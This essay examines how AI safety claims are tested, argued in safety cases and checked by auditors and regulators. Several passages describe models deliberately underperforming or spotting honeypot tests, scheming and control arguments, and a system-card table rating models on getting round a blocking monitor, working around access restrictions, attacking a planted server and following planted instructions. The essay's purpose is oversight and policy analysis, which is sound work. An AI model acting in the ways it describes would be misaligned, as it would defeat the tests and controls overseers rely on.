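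Evaluators can gain that advantage by working with a version of the model that has no safety training, or by training the model further on the dangerous task, while the public can only send prompts to the finished product. But if someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), they gain the same advantage and the conclusion no longer holds. The security of the developer's servers is then part of W, although the test results don't cover it. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that evaluators could match a hostile government that has its own specialists.

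They see no comparable solution for what a model might do by itself. It could use abilities that no human managed to elicit, or deliberately do badly on the test. Evaluators can set traps, known as honeypots, in which a model appears able to do harm unnoticed. The evaluators learn something important if the model tries to do harm, but if it doesn't, it may be well behaved or it may have recognised the trap.

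### Safety cases

Safety cases are the main attempt to state and support every step of this argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Nuclear and other safety-critical industries have used them for decades, and Bloomfield and Rushby were among the first to propose giving them a fixed structure.

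Bloomfield and Rushby divide traditional safety engineering into eight activities. Engineers describe the environment, state what the system should do in it, look for hazards, write safety requirements, and validate that those requirements deal with all the hazards. They then specify how the system will work and verify that the specification and the implementation satisfy the safety requirements. Finally, they argue in a safety case that all this is sufficient.

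AI makes most of these activities harder, for two reasons. Nobody understands a trained network well enough to specify how it works and verify that description. The developer of a general-purpose model also doesn't know where people will use it, so the first five activities largely fall to whoever builds a product on it. Bloomfield and Rushby think the "guaranteed safe AI" proposal covers only three of the eight activities and leaves out hazard analysis and requirements validation, which they consider among the most important and failure-prone.

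Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, distinguishes between a measured claim and a useful one. In aviation, an engineer may report the measured claim that a program passed a set of tests meeting a coverage standard called MC/DC. The useful claim might be that the program contains no unreachable code. An established theory of MC/DC testing connects the two. For an AI assistant, the measured claim is that the model refused 2,000 prompts, and the useful one is that it refuses at least 99.85 per cent of real requests. They say that AI evaluation lacks theories to connect such claims, and that random testing and red teaming therefore give "very low confidence".

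Assurance 2.0 also asks the people who write a case to look for reasons to doubt it. They record each doubt as a "defeater" and must either refute it or openly accept it as a remaining risk. For example, a reviewer of the assistant's case could record "the filter cannot read Hungarian" as a defeater for the claim that the filter flags 999 of every 1,000 dangerous drafts. The developer would then have to test the filter in Hungarian, block Hungarian conversations, or tell the person approving the release that the problem remains.

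When engineers don't understand a component well enough to make strong claims about it, they can put a simpler one around it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommend layers of such guards, ending in conventional components that engineers can check thoroughly. This suits a rule like "no program in this cluster can reach the internet", but it suits the assistant less well because the conventional code that does the withholding relies on another trained network to identify what to withhold.

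### Templates for frontier AI

The published templates for AI safety cases differ mainly in the claim they use to argue that a system is safe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one, and, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe. To argue inability, developers have to derive an upper bound on a model's capability from its failed attempts at dangerous tasks. A control argument depends less on the model and more on its safeguards, which engineers can attack and repair. As models become more capable, developers will find inability harder to argue and will have to rely on control or trustworthiness.

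Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, apply similar arguments to scheming, in which a model hides its pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. A developer could argue that the model is unable to scheme, that its scheming could not cause serious harm, or that safeguards would hold even if it tried to scheme. Balesni and colleagues explain how evaluations could support each argument and what it assumes, but acknowledge that developers have not yet confidently met many of these assumptions. Their template is therefore a useful list of research problems, but it is not evidence that any particular model is safe.

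Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who come from safety engineering and law, think that the AI alignment community's work on safety cases has important limitations, and they develop a case study on deceptive models and weapons of mass destruction. Barnett and Thiergart would require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, have outside experts review them, and stop development if the justifications were inadequate. Publishing the assumptions would be a small burden and would expose most of the errors described above. Stopping development is much more controversial, because Barnett and Thiergart themselves say that many of these assumptions cannot currently be justified well.

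In September 2026, two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper proposes that developers should need structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. OpenAI calls this ideal an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

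Several of the guidelines' precautions would support particular steps in the argument. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should track whether models recognise tests, and should set thresholds that block a run. This bears on whether the test results hold in use. Developers should also attack their own sandboxes (the closed environments in which models train) and keep records that agents cannot alter. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should review each case and that any one of them should be able to veto the run.

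These are good precautions, but a safety case also needs a definite claim and an argument that the precautions are enough. The vetoes give a worried reviewer real power, although all the reviewers work for the company that wants the run to continue. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so even a perfect safety case for a training run would not establish whether the model is safe to deploy.

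In November OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and from there to the public. The same month it engaged outside assessors to complement them. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the four claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will assess:

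- training did not give models an incentive to subvert safeguards;
- strong tests and red teaming do not elicit subversion;
- models have not attempted subversion during internal use;
- people could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

These claims have the advantage of being much easier to dispute than "the model is aligned". They also depend on one another. A clean record in internal use means little unless attempts would have left detectable traces, so Apollo needs the last claim to interpret the third. Even if all four are true, OpenAI still has to argue that the model will behave the same way for customers who give it different tools and tasks.

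A safety case can also make the people who write it overconfident. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. He also found that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Bloomfield and Rushby name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards of assurance, and recommend writing a counter-case, which argues that the system is unsafe.

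### The comparison with medicines and aircraft

A developer could reply that no other industry meets the standard implied by the five steps. Regulators approve medicines on trial results, without a proof of safety, and doctors have prescribed lithium for decades without fully understanding how it works. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves report that aviation verifies its software mainly by code review, automated analysis and testing, with very little formal verification, and that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure in that verification. If these methods are good enough for a flight computer, it seems pedantic to object when a chatbot's developer says that tests have shown it to be safe.

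Much of this argument is right. Calling AI unsafe until it is proven safe demands a proof that aviation has never provided. But test results for medicines and aircraft are stronger evidence for four reasons: the product is stable, people understand how it works, the trials are representative, and the criteria are agreed in advance. Language models lack some of these advantages more clearly than others.

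Stability is the easiest property for AI developers to match. A tablet approved in March contains the same drug in September. A developer can do even better by freezing a model, since every copy is then identical. Replacing models every few weeks weakens the evidence, but developers could change that practice.

AI systems are more like medicines than aircraft in how well people understand them. Testing alone cannot establish the one-in-a-billion failure rates that some critical systems need. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers also need near-complete knowledge of how the system works, what could go wrong, and how the design prevents it. Tests of a flight computer therefore check an existing explanation. Medicines are a better precedent for an AI developer, because a good trial can justify using a drug that nobody fully understands. But the trial supports a far weaker claim than a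 one-in-a-billion failure rate. International guidelines suggest that about 1,500 people should take a drug intended for long-term use before it is approved. If none of them has a particular reaction, the rule of three implies that it could still affect as many as one person in 500.

Regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004, after a longer trial found more heart attacks and strokes among people taking it. Approval means that the expected benefits outweigh the known risks for a stated use, and doctors know that this judgement may change. An AI developer could make a similar claim about an assistant that summarises letters, since someone can notice bad summaries and withdraw the product. The comparison fails for irreversible harms. Bloomfield and Rushby want decision-makers to ask how much damage a wrong decision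 could do before anyone detected it, and whether people could recover.

Representative trials are the hardest advantage of drug testing to reproduce for AI. A drug cannot recognise a clinical trial and behave differently in it, and most patients are not trying to make their medicine fail. Trials were a much poorer guide when people did try, as with the opioid OxyContin. US regulators approved it in 1995 with a label stating that its slow release was believed to reduce the risk of abuse, but users crushed the tablets and got the whole dose at once. The chemical-weapons assistant will face people trying to make it fail from its first day, and they can share any method that works.

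Medicine has agreed criteria partly because of its institutions. A drug company normally fixes its main measure of success before the trial, and a regulator decides whether the result is good enough. AI developers still set many of their own thresholds. OpenAI wants common ones. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes it as saying that standards can create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), its leaders later proposed that companies should have to show adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a capability threshold. They would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. The proposal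 leaves open who would enforce it. Governments could supply much of the missing agreement and enforcement without a scientific breakthrough, but agreeing on a pass mark would not show that passing prevents harm.

Separating these steps is pedantic when everyone involved already knows which ones the evidence supports. A doctor who hears that a drug is "safe" understands that it has side effects. People have no such shared understanding of "safe" for a language model, and a reader may well assume that someone has established its safety the way engineers do for aircraft.

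### Khlaaf's criticism

The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf thinks AI developers have encouraged this confusion by loosening the established terms. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), she objected to equating safety with a model's fit to human intentions or values. In safety engineering, a system is safe if it doesn't cause unacceptable harm in a defined setting, so it can do exactly what its makers intended and still be unsafe. She proposed that AI assessors state the conditions in which a system is meant to work, using the concept of an "operational design domain" from driverless cars.

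In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", replacing traditional methods and terms with ill-defined alternatives. They argue that this lowers the standard of safety, particularly for military systems.

One answer is that terms often change meaning between fields. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that the AI community uses "safety" for a wide range of harms, but they treat this mostly as a reason for care, since "hazard", "risk" and "confidence" also vary in meaning between communities. Another answer is that the traditional terms assume things that general-purpose models lack, such as a known use and a design that engineers understand. OpenAI gives a version of this answer when it attributes the difficulty of writing rigorous safety cases to the "emergent complexity" of each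 new generation of models.

Both answers partly rebut the accusation that developers loosened the terms to lower the standard, since engineers and metrologists also disagree about "validation" and nobody suspects them of that motive. The answers are weaker against the complaint about the result. If a general-purpose model lacks the known use and understood design that made older safety claims credible, that is a reason to make a more modest claim, not to use the old word for less evidence. "Safety case" is the term to watch, because OpenAI treated safety cases as an aspiration in September 2026 and seven weeks later listed them among the processes it had introduced. Those documents may be as rigorous as the nuclear industry's, but judging that requires reading the arguments in them.

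## Verification as independent checking of a company's statements

People outside OpenAI can rarely read its safety cases, let alone the test logs behind them, so someone with access has to read them and report whether the company's statements are true. People also call this work verification, but "claim checking" is a clearer name because the checker compares a statement with the facts, while an engineer who verifies a system compares it with its specification.

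ISO/IEC 17029, an international standard from 2019, sets rules for organisations that check claims in any industry. It defines verification as confirming that a claim about something that has already happened is truthful, and validation as confirming that a claim about an intended future use or outcome is plausible.

Suppose a cement company states that it emitted 40,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide last year. A verifier can confirm the figure from its fuel invoices and meter readings. If the company also states that a new kiln will save 10,000 tonnes over the next five years, nobody can confirm that yet, so a validator can only judge whether the assumptions are reasonable and whether the figure follows from them.

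The chat assistant's developer could state that the assistant refused all 2,000 prompts. This statement is about the past, so an outsider can verify it. The developer could also state that no more than two dangerous replies per million harmful requests will reach users next year. This statement is about the future, so under ISO/IEC 17029 an outsider can at most validate it as plausible, which is weaker than validation in the engineering sense.

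How much a check establishes depends on the claim being checked. If the developer states that its code never sends a flagged reply, the checker has to examine the code, so checking the claim includes verifying the system. A statement that the developer's safety team met twelve times in March can be checked against the team's calendar without examining the system, yet a press release could describe either statement as "independently verified".

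### A true statement about a low score

Suppose the developer has a test of 100 tasks in weapons chemistry and a policy of holding back any model that completes 20 or more. A new model completes 19, and the developer announces that it scored below the threshold. An auditor obtains the logs, regrades every answer and confirms that the tested model is the one on sale. The auditor has then verified that the whole announcement is true.

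Even if the auditor's report is correct, nobody yet knows whether the model is safe. The announcement was about the first run, so it would remain true even if the model completed 34 tasks after the auditor gave it a search engine. The tasks may cover textbook chemistry when the hard part of making a weapon is something else. The developer may also have picked the number 20 without much thought, and a model that completes 12 tasks may already be dangerous.

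Chance also matters when a score is this close to the threshold. If the tasks are independent, a model with a true success rate of 19 per cent would complete at least 20 of 100 new tasks about 44 per cent of the time.

The developer could have made stronger statements, which would take more work to check:

| Statement | What the auditor has to establish |
|---|---|
| "The model completed 19 of the 100 tasks" | The logs are genuine and the grading is right |
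| "We tested the model as our policy requires" | What the policy requires and what the staff did |
| "The model can't complete 20 of these tasks" | Nobody could get more out of it with better tools or more attempts |
| "The model gives nobody material help with chemical weapons" | Every step of the argument from the test to safety |

The developer decides which of these to publish. An honest developer may well prefer the first, because it is certainly true, but some readers will take it to mean the last.

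### Frontier AI auditing

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed proposal for checking AI companies' statements in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They define verification as confirming that a specific claim, commitment or property is true, and give the example of how much computing power a company used to train a model. They define evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems and of the organisations that run them. In an audit, the auditors use non-public information both to verify the company's claims about safety and security and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards.

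In NIST's outline, verification is one type of evaluation. Brundage and colleagues instead treat verification and evaluation as two types of "assessment", so what they call an "independent evaluation" need not involve checking claims.

An audit that checks a company's statements can catch a false score even when the company meets every standard, while checking the company against an outside standard can show that it promised too little, even if it kept every promise. The standards for this second check are regulations, industry best practice and the company's own safety policies. When only the company's policy covers a risk, the second check adds little, because the company has again set its own test.

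Auditors need private information partly because companies can leave out unfavorable results. If a developer ran ten tests and published only the nine good results, an auditor who saw only those nine would verify them all as true. Brundage and colleagues write that public information rarely shows whether a company has softened or withheld negative findings.

They also want auditors to examine the whole company. A model can do harm before release if staff use it internally or someone steals it, so testing the public product isn't enough to check every safety claim.

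Audits differ in how much a reader still has to take on trust. To make this visible, the proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level | What the auditors do | Confidence it should give | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Rely heavily on information from the company, and mainly examine a particular system | The findings hold if that information is accurate | The peak of current practice; the recommended baseline for all frontier AI |
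| AAL-2 | See more private information, rely less on the company's statements, and look at risks across the company | Fewer findings depend on the company's word | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted, across the company's systems, processes and risks | Higher again, but not enough to rule out serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Check enough directly to detect a company that is trying to mislead them | No deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

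In the example of the 19 tasks, an AAL-1 auditor might accept the company's logs as genuine, while an AAL-4 auditor would have to rule out tampering. Both would be checking the same statement, so a higher level makes the statement more certain but not more informative. In practice, readers should also learn more from audits at higher levels, because the auditors look at more of the company.

Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. They think an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its systems. Each finding should therefore list the conditions under which it holds and lapse when any of them stops being true.

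The 48 contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which test AI models or other products, so some of them would gain from a rule requiring companies to hire auditors. The argument could still be right, but their interest is a reason to look for evidence from people who don't share it. There is little such evidence, since according to the proposal, frontier AI auditing in the full sense did not yet exist.

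### Why companies bring in outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes the practice from the companies' side. It distinguishes three functions, which it calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

In confirmation, the assessor checks the developer's own work. One way is replication, which means running the same test again and which the Forum recommends especially for results close to a threshold, such as the 19 tasks. Replication can reveal a grading error or a score that depends on the exact wording of a prompt, but it can't reveal that the test measures the wrong thing. The assessor needs a methodology review to check, for instance, whether a test of knowledge about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or just general microbiology. This review is based on documents, so it can't catch mistakes that staff made while running the test.

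The last method is a holistic review, in which a reviewer follows the developer's reasoning from the results to a conclusion such as "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development". The reviewer looks for weak inferences and unstated assumptions. This goes well beyond narrow claim checking, because the reviewer can accept every number and still reject the conclusion.

When assessing robustness, assessors choose their own methods, which may include attacking the model's safeguards. The auditor who added a search engine and recorded 34 completed tasks was also using a self-chosen method. Brundage and colleagues would call this evaluation.

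Supplementation means hiring someone to provide expertise or staffing that the developer lacks. A chemist who designs the 100 tasks for the developer does valuable work, but she isn't checking anyone's claim, and someone else should review her test. "We worked with external experts" could describe any of the three functions, so a reader who wants to know whether anyone checked the results has to ask which one the experts performed.

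The Forum acknowledges that "verification" and "validation" have established meanings in other industries, and leaves mapping its functions onto them to a later publication. In its account, developers decide when and how deeply to involve assessors, whereas Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own measures and widen an audit when they find a problem. Auditing and regulatory compliance are outside the scope of the Forum's document. A developer that asks assessors only to confirm the 19 may never learn about the 34.

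### California's verification organisations

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a category of "independent verification organizations". The bill's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines them as AI auditors that a state agency has designated for "demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks posed by an AI system or model" and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so.

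The law does not define verification. Apart from the organisations' name, the word appears once, as a verb, in a clause about documents the agency needs to verify the information in an application. In that clause, the agency checks claims made by the auditing organisations. Those organisations could spend all their time assessing risks without confirming a company's statement or comparing a system with a specification.

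People who described the law used other words. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, mostly calls the work "assessments" and once "evaluations". CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes audits of compliance with state law, but under the final text an organisation can register without auditing such compliance. The headline's "requiring" is also misleading, because no company has to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit before it releases a model.

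SB 813 regulates the auditors much more than the AI. An applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the agency considers its expertise and independence. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing organisations, which must take account of conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity. It must state on its website that publishing these criteria doesn't mean the state recommends or endorses any AI system.

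In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a law-firm commentary on Mondaq, calls the phrase unclear but says it suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The clause covers only the fact that an audit was performed, not its findings, so an audit whose warnings the company ignored would presumably also be relevant, and would not help the company.

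The 2025 version of the bill would have given companies far more. According to the official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. The organizations would also have written their own certification requirements, within minimum rules set by the Attorney General. Legislators were right to drop this. Nobody had shown that certified models would be safer than others, and the presumption would have made the people harmed bear the risk that they weren't.

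An analysis for the California Assembly describes an intermediate version of the bill. A new state commission would have published minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for systems that do substantially better. The verification organisations would have been "effectively super-auditors" who could judge whether systems met the advanced standards. The law that Newsom signed keeps the organisations' name but omits the commission and both sets of standards.

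A companion law, AB 1405, covers the auditors who check whether AI companies have the controls that state law requires. According to the Mondaq commentary, auditors must register before offering or carrying out such audits in California from 1 January 2029. They may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the matter at the audited company within the previous 12 months. Every report must state its scope, results and limitations, and whether the company followed its own safety standards. An auditor could therefore report fully and accurately that a company followed its standards, even if those standards were weak.

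Neither law requires AI developers to undergo an audit. However, California's SB 1119 requires operators of companion chatbots to have independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven others, uses "verify" to mean that governments check what companies claim. Under SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies get powers to check their claims. Singer, Ziosi and their colleagues write that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and in Illinois, where the measure is SB 315.

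The federal government has asked for less. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. "Internal controls" is an accounting term for a company's procedures for preventing errors and fraud, and SB 813 also uses it in its definition of an audit. If a procedure requires two managers to approve every release, an auditor can confirm that they did without judging whether they should have.

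### The executive order and the November recommendations

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom sped up their implementation with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order moved the deadline for the verification organisations' criteria from 1 January 2028 to 1 May 2027, and gave the agency until 1 December 2027 to set up the register of auditors. It also told the agency to report by 16 November 2026 on whether several stronger measures were feasible, such as requiring developers to host verification organisations inside their laboratories and to report a wider range of incidents in which they lose control of a model.

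Two measures in the order use "verified", in different senses. One would have outsiders verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies file with the state. Checking a transparency report is mostly claim checking. But a safety framework consists largely of plans, and under ISO/IEC 17029 a claim that a plan will work falls under validation. The other measure is a "kill switch" for frontier models. A verification organisation would continually verify that the switch works. This is much closer to the engineering sense, since the switch has a simple specification (the model stops) and someone can test it.

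The order is partly circular for the filed documents. The organisations would verify them under standards "determined to be adequate by an independent verification organization", so the checkers would also approve the standards they check against.

The recommendations released in November fix this, at least on paper. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says that the state should set baseline standards for all AI companies, and that companies should undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. Licensed verification organisations would turn the standards into testing procedures, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu Agency report. They would have sufficient access to the models and give state regulators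 their unredacted findings.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state could revoke the licence of an organisation that lacks independence or expertise. Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and show that they can shut their models down in an emergency. The recommendations cover only catastrophic risks.

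Turning a standard into a test takes a lot of work. Suppose the state's standard requires that a model give nobody material help with chemical weapons. A licensed organisation would have to turn that requirement into something like the 2,000 prompts or the 100 tasks, and would need evidence that the resulting test is valid, which AI tests often lack. Two organisations could write tests of very different difficulty from the same requirement, but regulators could at least notice the difference if they saw unredacted findings.

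The recommendations have no legal force until the Legislature acts. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026, and Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly when he takes office in January. In the statement CalMatters quotes, he says he wants incident reporting and shutdown authority in law but doesn't mention mandatory verification, so that part may be harder to pass.

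The same week, the state's Attorney General sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. SB 813's clause about audits might eventually matter in cases like this, but the law does not take effect until January 2027, and the agency has not yet published its criteria.

### The case for outside checkers

Companies have good reasons to keep some safety information secret. For example, a full account of how a model's safeguards work would help people break them. Publishing everything is therefore not a realistic alternative to auditing. Brundage and colleagues argue that an independent expert can examine the private records and give outsiders a conclusion they can rely on, without sharing the records themselves.

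Developers also have a conflict of interest, because a developer that finds its model dangerous loses money by delaying it, and the people who run its tests know that. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told CBS News that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework". Brundage and colleagues report that outside testers at government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems before release, and that the developers then fixed them. An auditor who sees several companies can also carry good methods from one to another, and one thorough audit can save thousands of customers and insurers from investigating a model themselves.

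Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision to having governments do all this checking directly, both because few governments can hire and keep enough specialists and to avoid giving one institution all the power over AI. The weakness of the private model is that the auditors need customers.

### Payment, choice of auditor and access

SB 813 lets a verification organisation accept payment from the company it assesses, at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rules out paying for a favourable result, but the auditor still hopes to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues blame financial auditing failures such as Enron and Wirecard on auditors who earned most of their revenue from a few large clients. There are only a few frontier AI developers, so a firm that specialises in auditing them will probably depend on a few clients too.

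Auditors can be under pressure to please a company even when no money is involved. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, which can decline to work with them next time. The November recommendations therefore suggest that state officials might assign auditors to companies. This seems the most useful of the proposed safeguards, because it stops companies from choosing their own auditors without requiring the state to run tests. It would also stop companies from seeking out the licensed organisation that had written the easiest test.

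Another recommendation is to fund a public computing service through a surcharge on the fees that companies pay to auditors. If audits become mandatory, the surcharge is just a tax on developers. While audits remain voluntary, it would make companies a little less likely to commission them.

The small number of experts also makes independence harder to maintain. Among the people credited in *Trust but Verify*, one has since moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to the California emergency office that the state consulted on its recommendations. The report discloses these moves, and nothing suggests that anyone behaved improperly. But AB 1405's 12-month rule covers only people who move from a company to its auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want a waiting period for people who move from an auditor to a company, because an auditor who hopes to work at a laboratory has a reason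 to be lenient.

An independent auditor can check only what she has access to. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed current practice at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. With that access, an auditor can't read the logs behind the 19 completed tasks. She could rerun the tasks on the public model, but its safeguards may block many of them, and she could learn little about the original run from a lower score. The Forum says that replication may need a nearly identical version of the model and full records of the procedure, which are often hard to obtain. SB 813 doesn't give the organisations it creates a right to the model version or the records.

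### What to check against

Legislators can solve most problems of payment, choice and access by writing rules, as other industries have done. The lack of agreed criteria is harder to fix. The Forum notes that no technical standards exist for testing frontier capabilities, so different assessors' results are hard to compare. Brundage and colleagues agree that auditing needs "a meaningful set of safety and security standards", and SB 813 leaves the agency to work on these with groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. Such groups can agree on how to run and report a test long before anyone knows which score means that a model is safe.

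Before then, an auditor can usefully check whether a company ran the tests it announced, whether it published the bad results along with the good ones, and whether the model on sale is the one it tested. These are questions of fact, and a company that expects someone to ask them has a strong reason to be honest.

Readers may credit an auditor with checking more than she did. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" that has troubled financial auditing for years. The public believes that a clean audit guarantees the absence of fraud, but auditors promise much less. Similarly, if an AI auditor confirms that a model completed 19 tasks, people may say she verified that the model is safe. AB 1405 requires reports to describe their limitations, which should help people who read the whole report but will do less for those who see only the word "verified" in an announcement.

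## How test results are presented to regulators

Regulators also read such announcements. Critics of AI developers claim that when a model has only passed its evaluations, regulators are led to believe that its safety has been verified. This would be true only if developers presented test results as proof of safety and officials accepted them as proof. What developers present depends partly on the law, and only some laws require them to draw a conclusion about safety.

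### What the law requires

The EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to developers of models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones. Article 55 requires these developers to perform "model evaluation" with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (red teaming), and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. An annex requires them to document their results, criteria, metrics and how they looked for limitations, and the authorities can ask for this documentation. These provisions do not require a developer to declare that its model is safe.

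The Act requires a declaration that "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, comply with its requirements. It defines "conformity assessment" as the process of demonstrating whether such a system fulfils those requirements. This is verification in the engineering sense, with the Act's requirements as the specification. For most kinds of high-risk system, the supplier does the assessment itself. It "verifies" its quality management and development process, examines the technical documentation to "assess" whether the system complies, and signs the declaration. One of the requirements is that the supplier has judged the remaining risk acceptable, so the declaration includes a conclusion about safety. A general-purpose model doesn't go through this process unless someone builds a high-risk system with it.

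The code of practice for general-purpose models, which the European Commission published in July 2025, fills the gap for companies that choose to sign it. Its safety and security chapter requires them to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk. The report must include the evaluation results, a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable (including safety margins), and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A developer who took this seriously would have to set out most of the five-step argument from passed tests to safety.

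The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, is the state's main law on the subject. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information counts as the report, so developers can now meet the legal requirement with the same document they use to announce their test results.

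SB 53 forbids developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models or about how they manage that risk, but it doesn't require them to conclude that the risk is acceptable. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to a million dollars per violation.

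| Rule | Test results | A justified conclusion about safety |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Yes | No, though developers must assess and reduce the risks |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, against metrics and thresholds set in advance | Yes, in a declaration that the system meets the requirements |
| EU code of practice | Yes | Yes, with the conditions under which it would fail |
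| SB 53 | Yes, in summary | No, but a conclusion that the developer offers must not mislead |

A true statement can still be "misleading" under the law. For example, a developer might truthfully announce that its model scored below the threshold of 20 weapons-chemistry tasks when its staff already knew that the model completed 34 with a search engine. That announcement might still break the law, and the developer would find it hard to claim the good-faith exemption.

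SB 53 limits the ban through its definition of "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, an attack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The ban would therefore not cover a misleading claim about medical advice. SB 53 also requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls when this materially raises catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

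### "Better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol"

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, lists the main safety findings in seven numbered points. The third begins, "GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol." The overview never uses the word "verified". OpenAI writes that it used automated attacks to "validate" improvements in the model's resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around its refusals), and that it "know[s]" about the improvement from tests.

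The evidence for the third point is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The table gives six of the comparisons.

| Test | What counted as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked command | Trying to get round a second model that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Warnings | Working around an access error or a policy restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Honeypot | Attacking a planted server during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
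| Message board | Following improper instructions left for AI agents | 52% | 0% |
| Office work, default settings | Causing an unauthorised or harmful outcome | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Replayed coding tasks | Receiving a flag for severe misbehaviour | 0.135% | 0.063% |

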